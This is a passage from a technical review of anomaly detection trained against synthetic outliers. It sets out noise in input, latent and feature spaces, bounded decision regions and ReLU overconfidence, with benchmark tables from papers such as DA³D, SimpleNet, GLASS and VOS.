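up to logarithmic factors. Here $m$ is the number of normal points or noise points, whichever is smaller, and $d$ is the number of features. The smoothness is $\alpha$, while $k$ is larger when fewer points are close to the threshold. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) extends the guarantee for classification error to training sets that also contain known anomalies.

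The exponent shows how many samples may be needed. If $\alpha$ and $k$ are both 1, it is $-1/(d+3)$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data with one feature and about 8,000 times as much with ten. Real data may require fewer samples than the bound suggests, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

A small $S$ also does not guarantee a good boundary everywhere, because $S$ weights misclassified regions by how often noise lands in them. A detector can still be wrong across a large area that noise seldom reaches. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, point out that an ordinary neural classifier is not guaranteed to accept a compact region. Its last layer divides the feature space in two, and the half it treats as normal may correspond to an unbounded region of inputs. The training loss does not force the boundary to close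 where there are no noise points.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss among all networks of a prescribed size. When Zhou and colleagues tried a 27-layer network on the NSL-KDD network traffic data, training failed, apparently because the gradients became too small in the early layers. They succeeded with a three-layer network of width 500, which they trained on about 54,000 normal connections and an equal number of uniform noise points.

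As the training set grew, this network got better at recognising noise but worse at recognising two of the four types of real attack. Many attacks looked realistic enough to fall on the normal side of the boundary. The researchers solved this by moving the threshold so that the network rejected 5% of held-out normal connections. Their proof does not cover that step, because they trained with hinge loss, for which the ideal output is only +1 or −1 and does not preserve the order of the density ratios as it would under cross-entropy.

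They then compared detectors by AP, testing each type of attack separately against normal traffic. A random detector's AP equals the share of attacks in the test.

| Attack | Random | Classifier with uniform noise | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Probing | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Remote access | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Seizing administrator rights | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

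Noise alone worked better here than A³'s mean AUC of 0.62 would suggest, although the measures and data differ. The classifier learned enough about normal traffic to detect most of the disruptive attacks without having seen any. Isolation forest, which needs no synthetic outliers, still had a slightly higher AP on three of the four attack types. Both detectors performed poorly on attacks that gain access or administrator rights.

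## What high dimension does to random noise

With ten features, about one Gaussian outlier in 15,000 has every value within the range of the normal data. Each additional feature multiplies that share by 0.38. The share is one in three trillion for the 30 features of the card payments, and effectively zero for the hundreds of features in even a small image.

### Noise around a 28-by-28 image

An MNIST digit has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a point with 784 coordinates. After scaling, every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, and every possible image lies in a cube with sides of length 1. The noise from $\mathcal N(0.5, 1)$ has the same centre as this cube. One coordinate of a noise point falls between 0 and 1 with probability 0.383, and all 784 do so with probability

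$$0.383^{784} \approx 10^{-327}.$$

A computer drawing a billion noise points every second since the Big Bang would have drawn fewer than $10^{27}$ by now.

The squared distance of a noise point from the centre is a sum of 784 terms that average 1, so the distance is close to $\sqrt{784} = 28$, with a standard deviation of 0.7. An image can be at most $\sqrt{784 \times 0.5^2} = 14$ from the centre, at a corner of the cube. The noise therefore forms a thin shell at about twice the maximum distance of an image.

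A detector that flags everything more than 20 from the centre accepts every digit and misses fewer than one noise point in $10^{31}$, so its training loss can be practically zero. It also accepts a photograph of a shoe, a scrap of text and a square of random grey pixels, because these images lie within 20 of the centre too. A low training loss therefore isn't evidence that a detector recognises realistic anomalies.

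This doesn't contradict the theorem of Steinwart and colleagues. Only a fraction $10^{-327}$ of the noise lands in the cube, so mistakes about images add almost nothing to the theorem's measure of error.

Uniform noise stays inside the cube, but it is also easy to recognise. A uniform noise image has an average brightness of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across images, while a typical digit has an average brightness of about 0.13. A classifier can tell them apart by brightness without learning what a digit looks like.

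### What decides the boundary instead

Average brightness also separates digits from Gaussian noise. A detector that flags every image with an average brightness above 0.3 accepts nearly all digits and misses about one noise point in 100 million. On the training data it is about as good as the detector that uses distance from the centre, but only the brightness detector flags a bright photograph.

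Another detector might accept any image within a fixed radius of some training digit. Noise points are about 31 away from a digit, so a radius of 10 and a radius of 25 both exclude the noise. The smaller radius also rejects many images that are not digits, while the larger one accepts almost every image. Testing on noise therefore cannot show that a radius of 25 is too large, although testing on held-out digits would show if a radius were too small.

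The classifier's form, regularisation and features determine which of these boundaries it learns. A linear classifier can only separate the inputs with a flat surface, whereas a network can learn a curved one. Regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, favours some separating surfaces over others. Features determine which inputs the classifier treats as similar. These factors probably explain why A³ and ARGUE performed so differently when the same noise was their only counterexample.

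More training does little to improve the boundary. Under cross-entropy, the correction from each example is proportional to the gap between its label and the classifier's output, so a noise point with an output of 0.9999 contributes almost nothing. According to *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024), a classifier of images against noise can become very accurate before it has learned anything meaningful about images, after which its weights barely change.

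Adding more noise samples doesn't help much either. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates this with two one-dimensional Gaussians of standard deviation 1, centred at $m$ and $-m$. Their true log density ratio is $2mx$. Unless some samples fall on the opposite side of zero from their own Gaussian's centre, a classifier can keep lowering its loss by becoming steeper at zero, so its estimate of the ratio grows without limit. With $m = 3$, about one sample in 740 crosses over, and with $m = 6$, about one in a billion. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls such a gap a density chasm. In its toy experiment, exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly.

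### Closed and open regions

A classifier's form also affects whether the region it accepts is closed (bounded on every side) or open. The brightness detector's region is open, since it would accept a corrupted image with pixel values of minus one million.

In *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection*, Lau, Seck and colleagues (2023) measure how easily a type of classifier can enclose the normal data. Their measure, the closing number, is the smallest number of such classifiers whose accepted regions can overlap in a closed region with positive volume.

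| Classifier | Region that one accepts | Closing number with $n$ inputs | With 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial basis function (RBF) | A ball around a centre | 1 | 1 |
| Equality separator | A slab around a flat surface | $n$ | 784 |
| Half-space separator | Everything on one side of a flat surface | $n + 1$ | 785 |

In two dimensions, these closed regions are a circle, a parallelogram and a triangle. Lau and colleagues proposed the equality separator, which accepts points close to a flat surface and rejects those farther away on either side. In a neural network, it becomes a neuron whose activation peaks at $z = 0$ and falls in both directions, such as $e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}$. Ordinary neurons, which use a sigmoid or a ReLU ($\max(0, z)$), correspond to half-spaces. The closing number is then the minimum number of neurons a layer needs to enclose a region of the previous layer's space.

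Having enough neurons doesn't guarantee a closed region. Almost any $n$ slabs form a closed box, but half-spaces form a closed region only if they face inwards from all around. If $n+1$ half-spaces all contain the normal data and point in random directions, they close with probability $2^{-n}$, which is one in four in two dimensions and about $10^{-236}$ in 784. With $2n$ half-spaces, the probability rises to one half. Trained neurons don't point in random directions, and training against noise on every side of the data pushes them to surround it. The region they enclose may still be enormous. For example, the detector with its boundary at distance 20 accepts a closed region that contains every image.

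*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) proves that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected part of a decision region is unbounded. The result holds for ReLU and for continuous, strictly increasing activations such as the sigmoid. A network that takes 784 pixels as input therefore needs a layer of at least 785 neurons to enclose the digits. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) gives a similar condition for normal data in several separate clusters. Networks that are too narrow tend to connect the clusters with a path of points that they misclassify with high confidence.

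Lau and colleagues first tested these ideas on a toy problem with 100 points. Normal data lay on a circle of radius 1, training anomalies on a circle of radius 2, and test anomalies on a circle of radius 0.5, inside the normal data. A standard network with a half-space output and leaky ReLU activations had an AP of 0.62, below the 0.75 of a random ranking. A network with an equality separator as the output and bump activations had an AP of 0.99. Closing the boundary around the whole disc would not have been enough to pass this test, because the test anomalies lay inside the disc.

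They then trained networks on normal connections and denial-of-service attacks from NSL-KDD, and tested them on all four types of attack. Some versions also used generated outliers in training. The table gives the AP for each type.

| Attack | Random | Half-space | Half-space, generated outliers | Equality | Equality, generated outliers | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (known) | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
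| Probing | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Remote access | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Seizing administrator rights | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

The equality network was much better than the half-space network at detecting remote access, although its AP varied a lot between runs. The versions with generated outliers did worse on every type of attack, though for the half-space network the drop on the known type was too small to show in the rounded scores. An unsupervised one-class support vector machine scored 0.76 and 0.41 on the last two types, far better than any of these networks.

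RBF networks form closed decision regions most easily, but here they did little better than chance. An RBF neuron's output is almost zero except near its centre, so in many dimensions it learns almost nothing from most points. On a thyroid data set with 21 features, the RBF network's AP for the known disease was 0.03, against 0.91 for half-spaces and 0.93 for equality separators. On photographs of six manufactured products, represented by 1,024 features from a pretrained network, equality separators were best or tied for best on five, while the RBF version fitted even its training data poorly.

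A compromise is to put the radial function only at the output of an ordinary network. Ruff and colleagues did this in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* with the score $\|\phi(x)\|^2$, where $\phi(x)$ is the network's last layer of features. With handwritten letters as the outliers, this network detected anomalous MNIST digits better than a standard classifier did.

### Confidence far from the data

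An open region is dangerous because a network can make very confident predictions there. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for multi-class ReLU classifiers in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region its outputs are linear functions of the input plus a constant. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by an ever larger factor $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the path cannot leave one and come back later. Since there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one for good. From there on, the output for class $k$ is

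$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. Unless two classes have identical $v_k$, for almost every direction one class grows faster than all the others, and its predicted probability approaches 1. For a detector with a single output, the same argument sends the anomaly score towards 0 or 1 whenever the output has a nonzero slope in that direction. The proof doesn't determine which, so an absurd input may get a score of almost exactly 0.

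Using a different uncertainty score doesn't solve the problem. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that, under similar assumptions, other scores also settle at fixed values far from the data, even when they combine several ReLU networks. RBF networks do better because, as Hein and colleagues showed, their predictions become nearly uniform across the classes far from the data. The proof for ReLU does not automatically extend to smooth activations, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that the output of a network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged on both sides of the data.

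Hein and colleagues then trained image classifiers on equal numbers of real and noise images, with a penalty for confident predictions on noise. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values uniformly at random, then blurring the result. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the point where the classifier was most confident and applied the penalty there. The next table shows the AUC for using confidence to distinguish CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from other images.

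| Other images | Ordinary training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of the same kind | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Classrooms | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |

Training on noise let the detector recognise noise perfectly and made it much better at detecting house numbers, without reducing ordinary accuracy. It did not improve detection of classrooms or photographs of other objects, which resemble CIFAR-10 much more than noise does.

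Training on worst-case noise also moved the overconfidence farther away without removing it. Hein and colleagues multiplied random images by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. For CIFAR-10, the median factor rose from 8 with ordinary training to 45 with worst-case noise. For MNIST, it rose from 1.5 to $3 \times 10^{15}$, but for CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

Easy noise is therefore useful for training the detector to flag inputs far outside the normal range, where it would otherwise extrapolate. A broken sensor or a payment recorded in cents instead of dollars can produce such an input. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) uses a similar test for medical records, multiplying one variable by a large factor. A simple range check would also catch many of these errors and is probably worth running alongside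 noise training.

### Negative sampling for device failures

Random noise works much better as synthetic outliers when the data have few features. Sipple (2020), in *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, trained classifiers against uniform noise to find failures in the climate control of office buildings. For each feature, the noise covers the observed range plus a margin of 0.05 at either end. Sipple treats all the observed data as normal, including any unlabelled anomalies.

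Sipple's argument for the method is that noise rarely gets the wrong label in high dimensions. If each feature has a range of length 1, the noise box has sides of 1.1, and the share of noise inside the normal ranges is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1.1}\right)^{D}$$

for $D$ features. (The paper prints the fraction upside down.) That is 42% with nine features, 3% with 36 and less than $10^{-32}$ with 784. Sipple treats noise among the normal data as labelling errors, so the decline looks like good news. But a classifier learns the density ratio from places where it sees both classes, and this calculation shows those places disappearing.

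The best ratio of noise points to observed points grew slowly with dimension. It was 30 to 1 for the Shuttle data, which has nine features, and 60 to 1 for the Satellite data, which has 36. Sipple concludes that the ratio doesn't seem to grow exponentially and that the method scales to high dimensions.

However, these noise points leave the larger space almost empty. Cutting every feature's range in half divides the Shuttle box into 512 cells, with about 2,300 noise points in each. The Satellite box has 69 billion cells, and only about one in 220,000 contains a noise point. If the classifier works there, it must be generalising from very sparse examples.

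Sipple compared a neural network and a random forest, both trained on this noise, with four other detectors. The table shows their mean AUC alongside that of isolation forest and extended isolation forest, which splits the data at random angles.

| Data | Features | Network with noise | Random forest with noise | Isolation forest | Extended isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulcross (synthetic) | 4 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
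| Mammography | 6 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Smart Buildings | 7 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Shuttle | 9 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Forest Cover | 10 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Satellite | 36 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The clearest win is on the Smart Buildings data, where the anomalies suit the method unusually well. A reading is anomalous if the room is colder than the heating setpoint or warmer than the cooling setpoint, even if each of the three temperatures is ordinary on its own. If the three had the same range, five out of six random combinations would break this rule, so the noise contains many examples of the fault.

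For every detector, Sipple chose the settings that gave the best AUC, which requires labelled anomalies. The noise-trained networks did best when they were wide and shallow and used heavy dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random neurons during training. The choice of settings therefore depended partly on labels, and a user without labelled anomalies would have to guess which settings work best.

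The noise-trained detectors also stayed ahead on synthetic data with up to 32 features, and lost less than 4% when random values replaced a quarter of the features. The anomalies in the one synthetic data set that Sipple describes in full were uniform random points. If the other data sets were similar, the test anomalies came from much the same distribution as the training noise.

The deployment is more persuasive. The network monitored more than 15,000 devices in 145 buildings, each with 4 to 20 features, and over 44% of the devices it flagged led to a call for technical support. The faults it found included stuck dampers and failing sensors, but there is no count of those it missed.

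In their review, Ruff and colleagues say that classifying against uniform points from a cube quickly becomes ineffective as the dimension grows. They cite the level-set theorem in the same passage, so their objection concerns realistic sample sizes. They do not give a dimension at which the method fails, and Sipple's successes, mostly with ten features or fewer, are compatible with their warning. The Satellite result is the only real test of Sipple's claim about scaling, and its AUC of 0.73 is slightly better than the alternatives but not good. *LUNAR* (2021), a detector that classifies points by their distances to their neighbours, still uses uniform noise but adds harder outliers, made by perturbing some features of normal points.

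## Where to place the noise: inputs or features

An autoencoder can compress a 28-by-28 image from 784 pixel values to a latent code of 16 numbers. Random pixels almost never look like a picture, but random codes often decode to one because the decoder, which turns codes back into images, has only learned to produce images that resemble its training data. Gaussian noise can therefore give outliers that are trivial to detect when it is sampled in pixel space but informative for training when it is sampled in latent space.

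Part of the difference comes from dimension alone. Suppose normal codes follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each of $d$ dimensions, and the noise has the same centre and standard deviation 2. At distance $r$ from the centre, the ratio of normal to noise density is $2^d e^{-3r^2/8}$. With equal numbers of normal and noise points, the ideal boundary is therefore at $r \approx 1.36\sqrt d$.

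| Dimensions | Noise inside the boundary | Normal data outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 10% |
| 16 | 3.5% | 2% |
| 784 | Practically none | Practically none |

With 5 or 16 dimensions, the noise overlaps the normal data, so the classifier has to learn where one becomes more common than the other. The two hardly overlap with 784 dimensions, as is also the case with pixel noise.

### Noise in an autoencoder's latent space

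Schulze and colleagues tested latent noise in *Double-Adversarial Activation Anomaly Detection*, which introduces the detector DA³D. Like A³, it has an alarm network that examines the activations of a frozen autoencoder, but here the autoencoder is adversarial. During its training, another network is trained to distinguish its codes from samples of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the autoencoder is trained to make the two indistinguishable. Normal codes then fill a region of roughly known size, so a wider Gaussian with the same centre gives mostly unusual codes.

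Write $e$ for the encoder, $h$ for the decoder's activations and $a$ for the alarm network. For a normal example $x$, a noise input $\tilde x$ from $\mathcal N(0.5, 1)$ and an outlier code $z$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln\big(1 - a(h(e(x)))\big) - \ln a(h(e(\tilde x))) - \ln a(h(z)).$$

A simple version of DA³D draws $z$ from a Gaussian with standard deviation 2. The full version trains a generator to produce $z$. The generator is rewarded when the alarm network classifies its codes as normal, but another network, the critic, penalises codes that resemble those of real normal data. As the alarm network improves, the generator has to produce subtler outliers.

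The researchers compared both versions with A³, which had only input noise, on ten data sets. They used no known anomalies and averaged six runs. The table gives the AUC for nine of the data sets. The value before the slash is for clean training data, and the value after it is for training data with 1% hidden anomalies.

| Normal data | Input noise only (A³) | Gaussian latent noise | Trained generator |
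|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.86 |
| Census records, lower incomes | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.56 |
| Forest cover types 1–4 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.64 |
| Encrypted web look-ups | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.78 | 0.95 / 0.81 |
| Letters A–M (EMNIST) | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.69 / 0.63 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.74 |
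| Digits 0–4 (MNIST) | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.74 |
| Mammograms | 0.80 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.79 |
| Web addresses (URLs) | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.85 |
| **Mean of all ten** | **0.70 / 0.67** | **0.79 / 0.74** | **0.81 / 0.74** |

On the tenth data set, KDD network traffic, the AUC on clean data rose from 0.73 with input noise to 0.86 with the generator.

Input noise worked well enough for malicious URLs (0.88) and Fashion-MNIST (0.87), but it was worse than guessing on MNIST. A likely reason for the gap between the two image sets is how far the anomalies are from the normal data. Dimension can't explain it, because both sets consist of 28-by-28 pictures. In Fashion-MNIST, the normal classes are items such as trousers and coats, while four of the five anomalous classes are shoes or bags. In MNIST, the anomalous digits 5 to 9 consist of much the same strokes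 as the normal digits 0 to 4.

### Is it really the noise?

Some of the gain from 0.70 with A³ to 0.79 with DA³D may come from differences other than the noise in the latent space. The alarm network receives the activations of the whole target network in A³, but only the decoder's in DA³D. According to the ARGUE paper, A³ was designed around ordinary autoencoders, not adversarial ones. Layer sizes may also differ, because the researchers preferred a baseline's original architecture when its inventors had already tested the same data. DA³D also keeps the input noise, so its latent outliers supplement the input outliers rather than replace them.

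The comparison between 0.79 and 0.81 is cleaner because only the source of the latent outliers changes. Most of the generator's advantage comes from MNIST and the forest data, where results also varied a lot between runs. The two versions are within 0.02 of each other on the other seven data sets in the table. Plain Gaussian noise in a suitable space seems to provide most of the benefit, without the need to train two more networks against each other.

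For the bank, the change is more visible in AP, which on clean card data was 0.25 with input noise, 0.38 with Gaussian latent noise and 0.43 with the generator. But REPEN, a detector that learns features suited to distance-based outlier scores, got 0.41 without any synthetic outliers. On MNIST, GANomaly, which combines an autoencoder with adversarial training, had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the generator.

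DA³D also cannot distinguish a fraudulent payment from an ordinary one if the encoder gives both the same code. The decoder's activations depend only on the code, so both payments get the same score, whatever latent noise is chosen. For the card data the code has five numbers, so the encoder must discard a good deal of information, and it learned which information to keep by training only on ordinary payments.

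The researchers also varied the width of the latent sampling distribution for the version with the generator. Mean AUC was highest, at 0.81, when the standard deviation was 2, and fell to 0.78 when it was 1 or 4. Being wrong by a factor of two therefore lowered AUC by only 0.03, but the loss would probably be larger with plain Gaussian noise. At a standard deviation of 1, plain noise would have the same distribution as the normal codes, so the density ratio would be 1 everywhere and the classifier would learn nothing from the latent outliers. The generator can avoid this because the critic steers it away from normal codes.

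### Hidden anomalies in the training data

Schulze and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1% of the training data anomalous but labelled normal, as they had in their tests of ARGUE. The mean AUC fell by 0.03 with input noise, 0.05 with Gaussian latent noise and 0.07 with the generator, leaving both latent versions at 0.74.

Even 1% of hidden anomalies in the training data can do harm if they are dense enough compared with the noise around them. In a five-dimensional latent space where normal codes have standard deviation 1 and noise has standard deviation 2, noise is about 13 times as dense as normal data at a distance of 4 from the centre, so the ideal classifier flags that area. But if 1% of the supposedly normal codes form a tight cluster there, with standard deviation 0.5, they are about 76 times as dense as the noise in the middle of the cluster. The ideal classifier then accepts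 them, and will also accept later anomalies of the same type.

Fashion-MNIST had one of the largest drops, from 0.92 to 0.75 with Gaussian latent noise and from 0.90 to 0.74 with the generator, while the score with input noise fell by only 0.01. The researchers point out that shirts, an anomalous class, look much like T-shirts, a normal one, so the autoencoder may place their codes close together. They suspect that the generator then avoids hidden anomalies as if they were normal data. This can't fully explain the drop, because the plain Gaussian version has no critic and lost just as much. The autoencoder also trained on the hidden anomalies and may have learned to encode them as normal clothes.

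When the training data was contaminated, input noise alone did best on card payments, census records and Fashion-MNIST. Contamination also affects the latent space, because the autoencoder learns it from that data. A bank that suspects undetected fraud in its records should therefore remove what it can before training the autoencoder, not just before training the classifier.

### Noise on pretrained image features

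A network already trained on millions of other photographs avoids part of this problem, because hidden defects in a factory's own pictures cannot have shaped its features. *SimpleNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses such a network to inspect industrial products. For each location in an image, the network produces 1,536 numbers that describe the surrounding patch. A single linear layer, the adaptor, adjusts these features to the product. The program then copies every normal feature vector, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.015 to each number, and labels the copy anomalous. A small two-layer network, the discriminator, learns to tell the originals from the noisy copies. At inspection time, the program adds no noise and gives the image the score of its most suspicious location.

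Unlike the random points in earlier sections, each of these outliers starts at a real normal point, so their distribution is a blurred copy of the distribution of the normal data. In 1,536 dimensions the length of the noise is almost always close to $0.015\sqrt{1536} \approx 0.59$, so each outlier lies about that far from its normal point, in a random direction.

The discriminator can recognise the outliers almost entirely by features that hardly vary in good products. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 0.15 across normal patches and another has 0.0015. Adding the noise increases the first feature's spread by 0.5% and the second's tenfold. This helps with detecting a scratch that produces a combination of features never found on an intact surface, but it helps little with a defect that only pushes an already variable feature, such as brightness, slightly too far.

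The shape of noise can strongly affect detection performance, though the evidence here comes from noise added only to test inputs, not during training. *A quantum-inspired spiking variational autoencoder for robust anomaly detection at the LHC* (2026) reports that, in particle-physics data, Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions falls mostly where the data are sparse. Detection performance collapsed under this noise, but not when the noise was rescaled to the data's spread in each coordinate with the same total power.

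On MVTec AD, a standard set of 5,354 images covering 15 kinds of product and surface, SimpleNet told defective images from good ones with a mean AUC of 0.996. PatchCore, the best earlier method built on the same network, compares patches with a stored collection of normal ones and scored 0.991. The ablations suggest that the features matter at least as much as the noise. Taking features only from an early layer of the pretrained network reduced the AUC to 0.930. Leaving out the adaptor reduced the AUC only to 0.992, but using a more flexible, nonlinear adaptor reduced it to 0.983, and Liu and colleagues suspect overfitting. An adaptor that mapped all normal patches to a single point would make the noise easy to spot, but it could also remove the differences that reveal defects.

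They also varied the noise scale and found that 0.015 worked best. Wider noise loosens the boundary, so the detector misses defects, while very narrow noise makes training unstable. Like Sipple, they needed labelled anomalies to choose this setting.

### GLASS and what came after it

*A Unified Anomaly Synthesis Strategy with Gradient Ascent for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea in a method called GLASS. GLASS starts with the same Gaussian noise, then moves each outlier in the direction that makes the discriminator more likely to classify it as normal. A projection step keeps the result between 1 and 2 units from the original feature vector. GLASS also creates outliers in the images themselves by blending foreign textures into parts of normal images.

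The table gives the image-level AUC from its ablation for MVTec AD, for faint defects that five people picked from MVTec AD, and for artificial faint defects.

| Outliers in training | MVTec AD | Faint real defects | Faint artificial defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures only | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.944 |
| Gaussian feature noise only | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.841 |
| Both | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.946 |
| Both, with gradient steps | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.950 |
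| Both, with gradient steps and projection | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.956 |

Gaussian noise beats the textures on real defects, including the faint ones, but falls far behind on the artificial ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that textures are better for detecting weak, local defects, but the real defects are better evidence. The team made the artificial ones by blending altered image patches into normal pictures with the same formula that produces the training textures, which gives a detector trained on those textures an advantage.

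The noise scale hardly matters in GLASS because the projection sets the distance. With the same pretrained network and a standard deviation of 0.015, the noise alone has a length of about 0.59. This is below the minimum distance of 1, so the noise mainly supplies a random starting direction. Results are more sensitive to the minimum distance, which worked best between 0.5 and 1. SimpleNet's 0.59 falls in the same range, which suggests that the two methods use similar distances, although they set them differently.

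*A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (2025) presents this as steady progress, from pasting image patches to SimpleNet's undirected feature noise and then to directed outliers in GLASS and the related method PBAS. Newer work raises doubts about how much of this progress carries over to factories. Tao and Choi (2026) warn in *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* that synthetic defects may not reflect the physical processes that cause scratches, dents or bad soldering.

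*Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real damage to the reusable boxes that carry parts around a factory. Its synthetic defects came from Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that many methods use to shape artificial damage. Three detectors that need no real defects, including SimpleNet's successor SuperSimpleNet, reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90, while an ordinary supervised classifier trained only on synthetic defects got 0.65. Replacing Perlin noise with nine other noise types made no reliable difference. Neither did a custom recipe, except that SuperSimpleNet failed with it. Benchmark results did not carry over to the boxes, possibly because the synthetic and real defects lay in different directions in feature space.

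A score of 0.90 is useful, but far below the 0.99 or more that such methods reach on MVTec AD. Scores on that benchmark have almost no room to improve, so small differences between recipes are little help to a factory choosing one.

### Sampling the edge of each class

When the normal data come in labelled classes, there is another way to match the noise to the features. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, short for Virtual Outlier Synthesis, worked with networks that find and name objects in photographs. Such a network may confidently call a moose a car if it has never seen a moose. Their method takes the features $h$ from the layer before the output and fits a Gaussian to each class $k$, with its own mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. It then samples from these Gaussians and keeps only points of very low density:

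$$v \sim \mathcal N(\mu_k, \Sigma), \qquad \text{kept if } \mathcal N(v;\, \mu_k, \Sigma) < \varepsilon.$$

Du and colleagues draw 10,000 points per class and keep the least likely one. The network learns to give these virtual outliers a different uncertainty score from real objects while still learning its ordinary task. Because $\Sigma$ comes from the data, the noise is wider where the features vary more.

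In many dimensions, even low-density samples from the fitted Gaussian lie close to the data. In two dimensions, a typical sample lies about 1.2 fitted standard deviations from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 lies about 4.3 away. In 1,000 dimensions, the figures are about 31.6 and 34.2, a difference of only 8%, so the selection picks points just outside the shell where the class itself lies.

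The next table shows the AUC for telling familiar objects, from the PASCAL VOC photographs, from unfamiliar ones in another collection, COCO.

| Outliers in training | AUC |
|---|---|
| None, using the energy score | 0.837 |
| Images from a generative network | 0.837 |
| Real features plus Gaussian noise | 0.680 |
| Gaussian noise in feature space | 0.860 |
| Low-density samples (VOS) | 0.887 |

The energy score measures uncertainty from the network's ordinary outputs. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar objects, it wrongly accepted 57% of unfamiliar ones, and VOS reduced this to 48%. (This rate is the FPR95, with familiar objects as the positive class.) Plain Gaussian noise in feature space provides almost half of VOS's gain in AUC over the energy score.

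Surprisingly, adding noise to real features, as SimpleNet does, scored only 0.680 here, much worse than using no outliers. SimpleNet trains a separate discriminator on top of a frozen network, while VOS changes the network that also has to recognise objects. If the noise is too small for these features, that network gets contradictory labels for nearly identical points. The anomalies also differ, because SimpleNet detects defects such as scratches and the anomalies here are unfamiliar objects such as animals. A noise method that works on one network's features therefore needs to be tested again on another's.

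### A case from text and one from time series

In text, features can be a very poor match for the anomalies. *SIM* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual words that don't belong in a document, such as gibberish in a text message, using features from BERT, a language model that represents each word as a vector. BERT was built to capture meaning, so it gives "am" and "is" very similar vectors even where only one of them is grammatical.

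One method makes outliers by pushing a word's vector away from its nearest neighbours, by an amount proportional to its average distance from them. It then moves the vector back to its original distance from the centre of the batch, which removes length as an easy clue. Gaussian noise in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the vector it is added to, so it almost always makes the vector longer. For example, adding noise of length 5 to a vector of length 10 gives a vector of length about 11.2. A classifier could recognise such outliers by length without learning anything about language.

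Replacing the directed outliers with Gaussian noise reduced the AUC for finding anomalous words from 0.98 to 0.49 on corrupted text messages, from 0.75 to 0.43 on negative words in reviews, and from 0.72 to 0.49 on grammatical errors. TokenCore, which measures the distance to the nearest normal word and uses no outliers, scored 0.70, 0.82 and 0.64 on the same three tasks. Gaussian noise was therefore worse than using no outliers on all three, and TokenCore also beat the method with directed outliers on the reviews.

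The experiment doesn't prove that Gaussian noise fails on text in general. Yan and colleagues don't report searching for a better noise scale, and their detector is fragile in other ways. On the text messages, the AUC also fell to 0.49 when they kept the directed outliers but removed the part of the network that compares different segments of each vector.

For time series, *ASTER* (Hermary, Hicsonmez et al., 2026) feeds windows of sensor readings into GPT-2, an old language model, and trains a network to produce outliers among the resulting features. As in DA³D, this network is trained to fool the classifier. An ablation changes the features but keeps the method for making outliers. The table gives the AUC on server measurements (PSM) and readings from a water pump (PUMP).

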